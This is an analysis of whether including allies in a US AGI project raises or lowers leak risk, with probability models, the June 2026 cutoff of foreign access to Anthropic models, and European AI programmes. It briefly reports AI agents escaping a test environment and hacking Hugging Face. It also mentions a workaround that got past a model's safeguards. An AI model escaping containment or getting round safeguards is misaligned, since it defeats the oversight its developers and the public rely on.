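If Washington admits allies, the holders are the core project and its partners. Let p be the chance that the core project leaks to a hostile state, n the number of partners, and q the leak chance that each partner adds. Net leakage under inclusion is:

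1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

If Washington excludes allies, the core project can still leak, with the same chance p. The other risk is a parallel programme, and three things have to happen before it does any damage. Allies have to start it (chance s), it has to reach dangerous capability once started (chance c), and it has to leak once it gets there (chance r). With one such programme, net leakage under exclusion is:

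1 − (1 − p)(1 − s·c·r)

All of these chances must cover the same period, such as the first five years of the project, because the chance of a leak in one year can't be compared with the chance of a leak in five.

### A worked example

This calculation assumes that the core project has a 10% chance of leaking (p) and each partner has a 1% chance (q). It sets n = 8, the number of non-US founding members in MacAskill's plan for Forethought. The chance that all eight partners keep the secret is 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. Multiplying by the core project's 90% gives 83.0%, so the chance of at least one leak is 17.0%. If allies are excluded, the risk depends on how likely a parallel programme is and how capable it would be.

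| Policy | s | c | r | s·c·r | Net leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies admitted | – | – | – | – | 17.0% |
| Allies excluded, programme unlikely and weak | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% | 12.7% |
| Allies excluded, programme likely and capable | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% | 23.5% |

Exclusion lowers proliferation risk by about 4 percentage points in the weak-programme case and raises it by 6 to 7 points in the strong-programme case. The programme's security is the same in both rows. The difference comes entirely from whether allies try to build AGI themselves and whether they succeed.

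The two policies are equally risky when s·c·r equals 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is 7.7% here. This condition doesn't depend on p, the core project's own leak chance, because p appears in both formulas. A high p therefore doesn't favor either policy unless the policy itself changes p, but it does make the choice matter less. If p were 50%, the total risk would be 53.9% with inclusion and 51.5% or 57.5% with exclusion, so the gaps would be little more than half as large.

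The break-even value depends heavily on how many partners there are and how careful they are:

| Partners admitted | q = 0.5% | q = 1% | q = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 21.6% |

A project that admits only three partners carries both the risk of sharing and the risk of exclusion, because the five allies left outside might still build something. Its total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)³(1 − s·c·r), where s, c and r now describe the allies that Washington turned away. Ignoring the risk from those five makes admitting three partners look better than it is, since a parallel programme would then need only a 3% chance of starting, succeeding and leaking to make exclusion the worse policy.

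### Complications on the side of inclusion

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that allies admitted to the project build their own systems in secret. If there is a 10% chance that one of them tries, a 50% chance that it succeeds and a 50% chance that it leaks, the extra risk is 2.5%. The risk under inclusion then rises from 17.0% to 19.0%, and the break-even value from 7.7% to 10.0%. If members were as likely as outsiders to build a leaky programme, inclusion would always be worse, because it would add the risk of partners leaking from the shared project.

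*The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, presents a model that bears on whether members would keep such a promise. It analyses a technology race in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact does not need perfect monitoring, and it can hold without an outside enforcer because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for coming first are high, however, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The model's players are rivals, and an ally has other reasons to keep its word. Still, middle powers may be too far behind for their threat to resume racing to matter much to the leader.

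Common security rules might also make the core project safer. If admission came with rules that cut p from 10% to 5%, the figure for inclusion would fall to 12.3%, slightly below even the lower figure for exclusion. This is the only complication on this side that helps the case for admitting allies, and its effect is large. But it applies only if allied membership brings about security that Washington would not have imposed on its own, perhaps because partners demanded it or helped pay for it. Otherwise the closed project would get the same improvement. A larger joint project could instead raise p by giving spies more people to recruit.

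All the partners also have to follow the common rules, and economists have studied a similar problem. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, modelled firms whose risk depends on whether other firms protect themselves. When the firms are identical, there are two stable outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks: all of them invest in protection, or none do. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* explains the reasoning with airlines. An airline has less reason to screen if other airlines don't, because it remains vulnerable. Hare and Goldstein (2010), in *The interdependent security problem in the defense industrial base*, extended the model to the theft of knowledge from a network of defence contractors, a setting much closer to an AGI project.

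For allies, this means q depends partly on the project's rules. If Germany expects Canada to leak the same weights, Germany gains less from its own spending on security, and all the partners could become careless. With q at 3% for all eight, inclusion would give 29.5%, well above both figures for exclusion. Inspections and penalties could push all the partners towards investing in security.

### Complications on the side of exclusion

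A shut-out ally could also steal from the core project and then lose what it stole. A 10% chance of a successful theft, followed by a 50% chance that the copy leaks, adds a 5% risk. In the weak-programme case, this raises the total risk under exclusion from 12.7% to 17.1%, just above the risk under inclusion. Stolen methods would also raise c, so the two risks would grow together. This matters because an ally with no realistic chance of building AGI might still be good at spying.

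Excluded allies might also run more than one parallel programme. Three separate programmes, each with the weak programme's 3% risk, would bring the total risk under exclusion to 17.9%. Allies that pooled their efforts would present fewer targets, but their joint programme would probably have a higher c than any of the three.

A programme that lags behind the core project has less advanced technology to leak, so its leak does less harm, which favours exclusion. One way to account for this is to multiply s·c·r by the harm of such a leak as a fraction of the harm of a core leak. If that fraction is half, the strong programme counts for 7.5% instead of 15%, and exclusion's total is 16.8%, just under inclusion's 17.0%. These totals are no longer pure probabilities, because a leak from the parallel programme counts as half a leak.

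How quickly a lag reduces the harm is uncertain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which the computing power used for training stops growing and the power used to run models grows a hundredfold. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training, which has been falling about fourfold a year for a model of fixed ability. On that measure, weights from a programme one year behind are worth a quarter as much, and the figure for exclusion in the strong-programme case falls to 13.4%. But money saved is a poor measure of danger, because a model that can help a terrorist group make a pathogen remains dangerous even if a rich laboratory could retrain it cheaply. The high cost of running models in this scenario would hold back poor thieves more than a state, whichever project they stole from.

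The lag is easy to count twice. If c is the chance that a programme reaches a capability that China would want and does not have, a programme that lags far behind already has a low c, and its leaks need no further discount. The same programme would have a higher c for a criminal group, so each kind of thief needs a separate calculation.

The level of r is also open to question. Opponents of exclusion expect a programme that is catching up to neglect security. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether a laggard rushes depends on its relationship with the leader. In the paper's model, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits to deploy a risky technology until it has caught up. Most allies fit that description better than China does. This is weak evidence against a high r, because the model covers premature deployment, and a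 government that is patient about deployment can still guard its servers badly.

### Correlated failures, and allies as proliferators

Both formulas treat leaks as independent, although partners in one project would probably share some flaws. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar point that AI agents built on a small number of similar models can share security vulnerabilities and ways of failing. At the extreme, all eight partners would have the same flaws and leak together or not at all. They would then add 1% between them instead of 7.7%, and inclusion would give 10.9%, less than exclusion in either case.

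The total risk is lower when partners share flaws than when each has its own. One leak is enough to lose the secret, so a flaw that exposes eight partners does no more damage than a flaw that exposes one. This benefit disappears if attackers try harder to find a flaw because so many partners share it, since that raises q. A parallel programme that bought the same chips and software as the core project would also share some of its flaws, so it would add less than s·c·r to the total.

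Finally, net leakage doesn't count an ally's own possession of AGI, which some people think is dangerous in itself. Suppose it is a tenth as bad as a hostile state getting the technology. If members receive the weights, inclusion is certain to cause this harm, so its score rises by 10 points, to 27.0. Under exclusion, an ally gets AGI only with probability s·c, so the score rises by 3 points, to 26.5, in the strong-programme case and by 0.6, to 13.3, in the weak one. Even this modest weight reverses the result in the strong-programme case. The penalty largely disappears if members can use the model but it stays on American servers.

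### Where the numbers could come from

Past thefts provide almost no data for estimating p. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. This could mean that defences worked, that thieves had little reason to try hard, or that thefts went unnoticed or undisclosed.

Forecasts are the next best source. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) counts a project as meeting one of RAND's security levels for model weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding kind of attacker from stealing them in under two months. A project that only just met this standard and faced six independent attempts in a year would have about a 26% chance of losing its weights. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops the first may well stop the second. Even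 so, p = 10% over several years is not especially pessimistic for a project under constant attack.

Dean also estimates the risk from insiders, assuming that about 0.5% of the staff with access to the leading American company's most sensitive recent work are leaking it to China, rising to 1% in 2026. He says the starting figure roughly matches the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important employees. At 0.5%, a partner with 20 such people would have nearly a 10% chance of employing at least one leaker, about ten times the q in the example, while a core project with 1,000 would have a chance above 99%. If Dean is right, a project of that size has probably already lost its algorithmic secrets, so admitting allies makes almost no difference to the risk of losing them. Weights are harder for a single insider to take, so they need a separate calculation with a much lower p.

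The published model closest in form comes from research on conspiracy theories. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) calculates how long a group can keep a secret if each member has a small chance of exposing it each year. It estimates that chance from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to about 250 in a million per person per year. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later revised the formula, but only for groups that change in size.

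For a partner with 500 people who know the secret, those rates imply a chance of exposure between 0.2% and 11% in one year. That range is wide enough to include the example's q of 1% and almost any other figure that either side of the argument would propose. The rates also fit espionage poorly, because Grimes left out discovery by outsiders and studied secrets that became public, while a successful spy tries to avoid detection. He biased the rates downward by counting everyone on the staff as knowing the secret, and upward by using only secrets that came out.

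### The questions that decide the sign

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the total matters less than which inputs can reverse the result. There are five main questions. The thresholds below come from the worked example and leave out the complications.

1. **Will allies build?** If a parallel programme has a 50% chance of succeeding and then a 50% chance of leaking, exclusion is the riskier policy once s passes 31%. If its chance of success is only 20%, s has to pass 77%. Only the part of s that exclusion causes counts.
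2. **Can they reach dangerous capability?** With s at 30% and c at 20%, exclusion stays safer even if the programme is certain to leak.
3. **Would their programme leak?** For the strong programme, exclusion is riskier if r is above 26%.
4. **Do partners leak?** If q is below 0.4%, inclusion is safer even against the weak programme. If it is above 2.0%, exclusion is safer even against the strong one.
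5. **Do common rules hold?** Rules that cut the core project's leak chance from 10% to 5.4% make inclusion as safe as exclusion in the weak-programme case. If excluded allies would build nothing at all, the rules would have to cut it to 2.5%. Members would also have to obey any ban on frontier programmes at home.

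## How allies responded to the June 2026 cutoff of foreign access

In June 2026, the US government cut foreigners off from two of the world's most capable AI models for just under three weeks. This is the closest test so far of whether allies will build their own frontier systems if the US shuts them out. But the allies lost access to finished models rather than a share in a project to build them, and the US reversed the decision before most governments could have changed their budgets.

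### The cutoff and its reversal

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to National Law Review, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. British citizens therefore lost access, three days after the release, to a model their government had helped to test.

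On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. This included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. No earlier export control had targeted specific AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

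Talks between the company and the government on June 15 ended without agreement. Lutnick joined remotely from the G7 summit in France, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

A second letter, on June 26, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to that model for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. DW describes the recipients as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave a few vetted partners access first.

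Washington withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's letter, which refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* says the company would also give the government models to evaluate before release. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

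Foreigners no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but most still could not use it. In July, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist wrote in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* (2026) that only government-approved organisations had access.

### Legal grounds and disputed reasons

The June 12 letter required the same licence for every foreign person, whether a Canadian hospital or a Russian intelligence service. It relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern about military-intelligence users some factual basis. But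 they say there is no precedent for using these powers to cover every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

It is also unclear whether the department had the power to control remote use. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. A bill in Congress would give it authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

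The government's reasons are disputed. Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said other public models had the same abilities. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

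A third explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation or reverse engineering. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account comes from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If the account is true, the cutoff was partly an attempt to contain a leak to China. If the dispute was only about safeguards, officials were worried about misuse by anyone and restricted access by nationality because that was what export law allowed them to control. None of the three explanations involves a leak by an ally.

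Hoefer also distinguishes two tests a government could use in future. It could restrict a model only if the model gives adversaries something they can't already get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. The first test would make cutoffs rare, but under the second, allies could lose access to almost any new frontier model, since nearly all have some capability that an official might call sensitive. In June, Washington had published no standard from which allies could tell which test applied.

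### Alarm, then bargaining for access

The G7 summit opened on June 15, three days after the letter, and Semafor expected the cutoff to dominate it. The European Union said the decision underlined its need for "technological sovereignty". Canada's leader said the decision showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies.

Both statements fit the argument that exclusion drives allies to build their own AI, but the EU also wanted to be included again. It called for cooperation on developing frontier systems (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. In late June, around the time the cutoff ended, the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, after France dropped its initial opposition.

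Japan and South Korea had already joined Pax Silica, and neither government seems to have publicly protested the cutoff. Both rely on American military protection, so they may have been concerned but preferred to complain in private. Brookings sees their membership as a sign that middle powers without a framework of their own still align with Washington by default, even though they trust it less.

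Canada had more to lose than most allies. Its cyber-defence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model before the shutdown, and AI minister Evan Solomon had called that access essential for protecting Canadian institutions. Canada's national AI strategy supports Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and open models that no single government can switch off. Geist thinks this will not be enough, because Canada cannot outspend or outbuild the American companies and many organisations cannot rely on open models alone.

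Geist proposes using trade talks instead. Washington had just declined to renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could lead to years of negotiations. He wants Canada to ask for a legal assurance that its firms will face the same security requirements as American ones and will not be excluded by nationality. If Washington refuses, he would settle for Canada getting access before other allies. This is his own proposal, not Canadian policy. Bargaining for priority in this way could set allies against each other and make a joint programme harder to organise.

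Britain moved closer to Washington and has so far continued to seek more American AI despite the fear of losing it. On September 22, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems, intended to help their armed forces work together and to protect critical infrastructure. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, some British policymakers worry about an American "kill switch" and about depending more heavily on an ally they do not trust. In October, Britain persuaded Washington to drop its request that companies withhold new models from the AI Security Institute.

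Britain has a Sovereign AI unit, which the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes as working like a venture capital firm that helps companies grow. It has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. A unit like this could strengthen British industry without creating a frontier model for China to steal.

Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, makes a similar distinction in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*. She compares computing power to the essential supplies a country keeps for emergencies, and argues that Europe needs enough to cope if markets or politics turn against it. But she adds that this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI". A government that talks about AI sovereignty may therefore want reliable servers more than its own AGI.

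### The joint statements of September and November

On September 21, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* during the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* counts 22 leaders who back the call, including Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and the European Commission's Ursula von der Leyen. Other outlets count 20 or 21 countries plus the EU, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

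The non-binding statement calls for AI companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give outside experts enough access to assess the risks. It calls for governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI systems reach agreed capability thresholds.

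Safety incidents seem to have prompted the statement more than the June cutoff did. The statement refers to AI systems that had escaped tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the background, including OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. The statement comes closest to the allies' complaint about June in a line about not widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

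The list of signatories does not look like the start of an allied frontier programme either. The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026) notes that Britain, France and Japan had not signed, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* adds South Korea. These are some of the middle powers that could contribute most to such a programme. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action", but sees it as a possible sign that middle powers are building networks to coordinate on AI. It also mentions an October speech in which Solomon, the Canadian minister, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI as well as regulate it. That speech comes closer to calling for a shared programme than the September statement does.

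Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration in Paris on November 9, along with Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits governments and companies to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to warning each other about serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it, as did the European company Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but the US government did not. The declaration says that advanced AI should be "widely available to all", but it doesn't guarantee any country access to American models or commit any country to building its own.

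Burnham wants to go further during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. In December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico report, described his plan for a pact on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester the following November. Few people know what form the pact would take. He would need both Washington and Beijing to agree to it, so the plan is hardly an attempt to escape American control.

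### Which plans came first

Exclusion is to blame only for programmes that allies would not have started anyway, so plans made before June matter. Well before the cutoff, France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. CFG, a think tank that supported the idea, expected it to be the best-funded non-profit AI effort in the world. In December 2025, Canada and the EU said they would explore basic AI research that built partly on the initiative, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). If a European frontier programme started work after June, that alone would therefore not show that the cutoff had caused it. A change in the programme's budget or timetable would be better evidence of the cutoff's effect.

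Other governments had also begun investing in domestic AI before the cutoff. *The State of AI in Canada* (Cohen, 2026) reported in January that countries including Britain, France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were investing heavily in domestic computing power and frontier models. Canada's 2025 budget had already backed domestic computing capacity, which Policy Magazine's *Canada’s AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change* describes as an attempt to avoid becoming a client of American technology companies. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary said it would work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, but insisted that this would not weaken ties with the United States (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

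The most direct calls for new models came from outside government. Two days after the letter, the European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded that Europe triple its public spending on developing AI models and expand two existing programmes, OpenEuroLLM and SOOFI. In August, a memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposed that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models, arguing that they would otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind.

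| Date | Step | Who took it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Budget support for domestic computing | Canada | National capacity |
| Planned for early 2026 | European Frontier AI Initiative | France, Germany and the Commission | Frontier models |
| April 2026 | Plan for joint work on AI security | Britain | Security and influence |
| **June 12, 2026** | **Cutoff of foreign access** | **United States** | |
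| June 14 | Demand to triple spending on European models | Industry group | European models |
| Late June | Entry into Pax Silica | EU | Supply chains shared with the US |
| August | Proposal for a multinational partnership | Researchers | Frontier models |
| September 21 | Call for control of frontier AI | About 20 countries and the EU | Common rules |
| September 22 | Partnership on AI and autonomy | Britain and the US | Closer military ties |
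| November 9 | Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Common rules |

The only government plan for frontier models in the table predates the cutoff. The steps governments took after June are about common rules or closer ties with Washington. This is weak evidence against the idea that even a brief exclusion sets off a rush to build. A government that decided in July to build a frontier system might need more than six months to find the money and agree terms with its partners. Some governments may also have decided not to build one because Fable 5 came back so quickly, in which case a longer cutoff could have had a much larger effect.

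The comparison is also weakened by allies' worries about American power before June. At Davos in January, Carney called for middle powers to coordinate more closely in response to economic coercion and a fragmenting world order, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. If some of the earlier AI plans were a response to the same worry, fear of exclusion was already affecting behaviour before the cutoff, and a comparison that starts in June will underestimate its effect. Later events also make it hard to attribute everything that followed to the cutoff. The hacking incidents in July gave governments a separate reason to want control over AI, and the White House's September request to withhold models from Britain gave the British government another reason to doubt American promises.

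### How much a cutoff of finished models can show

For the first two weeks, Americans lost the models too. Neither a Canadian bank nor its competitor in New York could use Fable 5, so the shutdown put Canada at no disadvantage to the United States. This changed on June 26, when selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back while the public in every country still had neither model. The continuing limits on Mythos 5 are a better guide than the initial shutdown to how allies would react if the United States kept its most capable systems for itself. But even these limits exist partly for security reasons and also exclude most American companies.

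The rule about Anthropic's own staff is the part of the episode most like exclusion from a core project. Until the second letter, the company's foreign researchers needed a licence to use its two best models, even if they worked in California. Some might have left for laboratories abroad if the restriction had lasted a year, but two weeks was too short to show whether they would.

The episode gives some information about whether excluded allies would try to build their own systems, but almost none about how much they would leak. Washington did not take weights or training methods back from any allied government, and the cutoff did not create a new laboratory for China to attack. Even if the single-source report about a China-linked group is correct, it describes misuse of an American company's running model and does not show whether the group got in through an ally or whether excluding allies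 would have stopped it.

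## Whether an allied programme could reach the frontier, and how much it would leak

A parallel programme adds to net leakage only if it builds something worth stealing (chance c in the earlier formula) and then leaks it (chance r). Until late 2026, any figure for c was a guess about programmes that barely existed. On December 2, 2026, seven European governments launched a joint AI laboratory in Paris, and its announced resources can at least be compared with American ones.

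### The European Future AI Initiative

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg started the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. According to Libnanews, the presidency values the first phase at over €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The seven governments are also considering providing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models.

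EFAI's share of 100 million GPU-hours equals about 11,400 processors running day and night for a year. Jupiter, a single public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000. If each processor draws about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, EFAI's share would need about 23 megawatts. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, has about 946 megawatts, or roughly 40 times as much. The gap in money is wider. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is about $2 billion a day, which is more than the whole value of EFAI's first phase.

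EFAI may not need to match them, because it plans to take a different approach from today's leading models. It intends to work on models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, and on new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes the goal as going beyond current large language models. If the present approach stalls and one of these alternatives works, Europe could catch up cheaply. However, a method that works in small experiments usually has to be scaled up before it can compete, and EFAI would then face the same shortage of chips.

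EFAI appears to be a new name for the European Frontier AI Initiative, the Franco-German plan that predates the June cutoff. In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that it would be a non-profit laboratory whose funding, location and leadership were still undecided. Ten months later, five more countries have joined and it has some form of budget, but it still has no director. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

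The cutoff may have helped win support for it. At the launch summit, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. But governments that feared disempowerment would presumably have found more money and moved faster.

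### Computing power and other allied efforts

The EU's plans for computing power are much larger than its plans for a laboratory. On July 30, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) invited companies to build and run very large AI data centres, from which the EU and its member states would buy computing time. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* gives a target of over €30 billion in investment, most of it private, for up to seven sites.

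Four of the EU's seven planned AI data centres would have 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips and the other three would have 40,000 to 100,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. The Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. They will then have 18 months to build, so the first sites would open around the second half of 2028.

| Effort | Announced scale | Aim |
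|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Over €1 billion in resources; 100 million GPU-hours a year under study | New kinds of model and tools for science |
| EU gigafactories | Over €30 billion sought; 220,000 to 600,000 chips if all seven open | Computing time for public and private customers |
| EUROPA consortium | A model with more than 400 billion parameters | Open frontier model in 24 languages |
| Next Frontier AI (Germany) | Three new laboratories | Leapfrogging today's best models |
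| Mistral and ASML | Shared European computing capacity | Advanced models and AI infrastructure |

In February, before the cutoff, the EU opened the contest that EUROPA later won. The European Commission announced the winner a week after the cutoff (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, an Italian company, leads the consortium. The German project is a competition run by SPRIND, the government's innovation agency (*Next Frontier AI*). Mistral, the French model developer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, announced their plan at the December summit. Outside Europe, Canada supports Cohere.

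Splitting the effort this way probably lowers the chance that any one programme reaches the frontier and raises the number of places that could leak. Brookings argues that scattered projects worth a few billion dollars each fall short, and the seven gigafactories, at €30 billion in total, average a little over €4 billion each. They could make up some of the difference if one project could use all of them, but separate consortia will run them and sell time to many customers.

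More than 100 experts advising the EU concluded that Europe did not yet have computing infrastructure and growth capital on the scale that frontier AI requires (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, 2026). They thought the next one to two years could be decisive. The experts first met in April 2026, so the gigafactories would probably open after that period.

### Whether allies could do it together

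*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that allies could build frontier models. Its 29 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, write about "AI bridge powers", countries with talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Their main economic argument is that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people later use it, so ten countries that share one model can split that cost ten ways. Each country then pays to run the model for its own users.

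The countries would start far behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI's data showed American computing clusters with the power of about 1,079,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. China had 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues project how much the leading developer would have to spend to stay in front:

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
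| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The memo's projections start from an estimated $480 million for xAI's Grok 4 and $3 billion for the cluster behind Grok 3. They assume that costs keep growing at past rates, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 for clusters. The projections cover a single run or cluster and exclude salaries, but a leading company may carry out several such projects a year. The memo also cites the expectation of Anthropic's chief executive that runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the memo's own figure.

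Even by the lower estimate, EFAI would fall far short of the frontier. Assuming a GPU-hour rents for $2 to $3, EFAI's yearly computing time would be worth $200 million to $300 million, at most about a quarter of the cost of one leading training run in 2026.

The Blueprint predicts that pooled resources and clever choices will close the gap. It cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less than the leaders and achieved performance "below but comparable" to theirs. It also assumed that five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, would be ready by 2027. Under the call the EU has now published, they would be ready about a year later, and some would be much smaller.

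The Blueprint's claim about talent should also be discounted somewhat. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That would include a researcher who was born in Iran, has worked in California for 20 years, and may not want to move to Paris.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a real attempt would cost far more, about $500 billion over four years. His estimate is more than ten times the combined cost of the Blueprint's leading clusters for 2026, 2027 and 2028, mainly because he prices an entire competitive programme. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of the interview, he expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He believes rich democracies could afford this between them, but that probably no finance ministry would agree to pay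 its share.

He would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe has the economic base but neither a frontier laboratory nor the computing power to train a frontier model. Canada has talent and, like Australia, could host data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea are among the most capable allies and would add more, but he leaves them out because he thinks they depend too heavily on American security guarantees to be reliable members.

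Washington could also get members to leave one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering one government large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. It could threaten others over trade or defence. To prevent defections, Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in ways that are hard to reverse.

Six months before EFAI launched, Leicht criticised existing European policy for "massively underfunded subsidies for blue-skies research" that would produce results only after American superintelligence was in use. His criticism also seems to apply to EFAI. Brookings is more optimistic about cooperation, but it aims only for middle powers to keep some choice between the United States and China.

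Much of this disagreement is about how close to the frontier an ally needs to get. A model somewhat behind the best could still keep a tax office running when Washington cuts off access, and the Blueprint would count that as a benefit even if the partnership never caught up. China would have little reason to steal such a model. On present plans, c looks low until at least 2028 for anything like today's leading models. A programme on Leicht's scale would have a much higher c, but no government has started one.

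### Chips as an American veto

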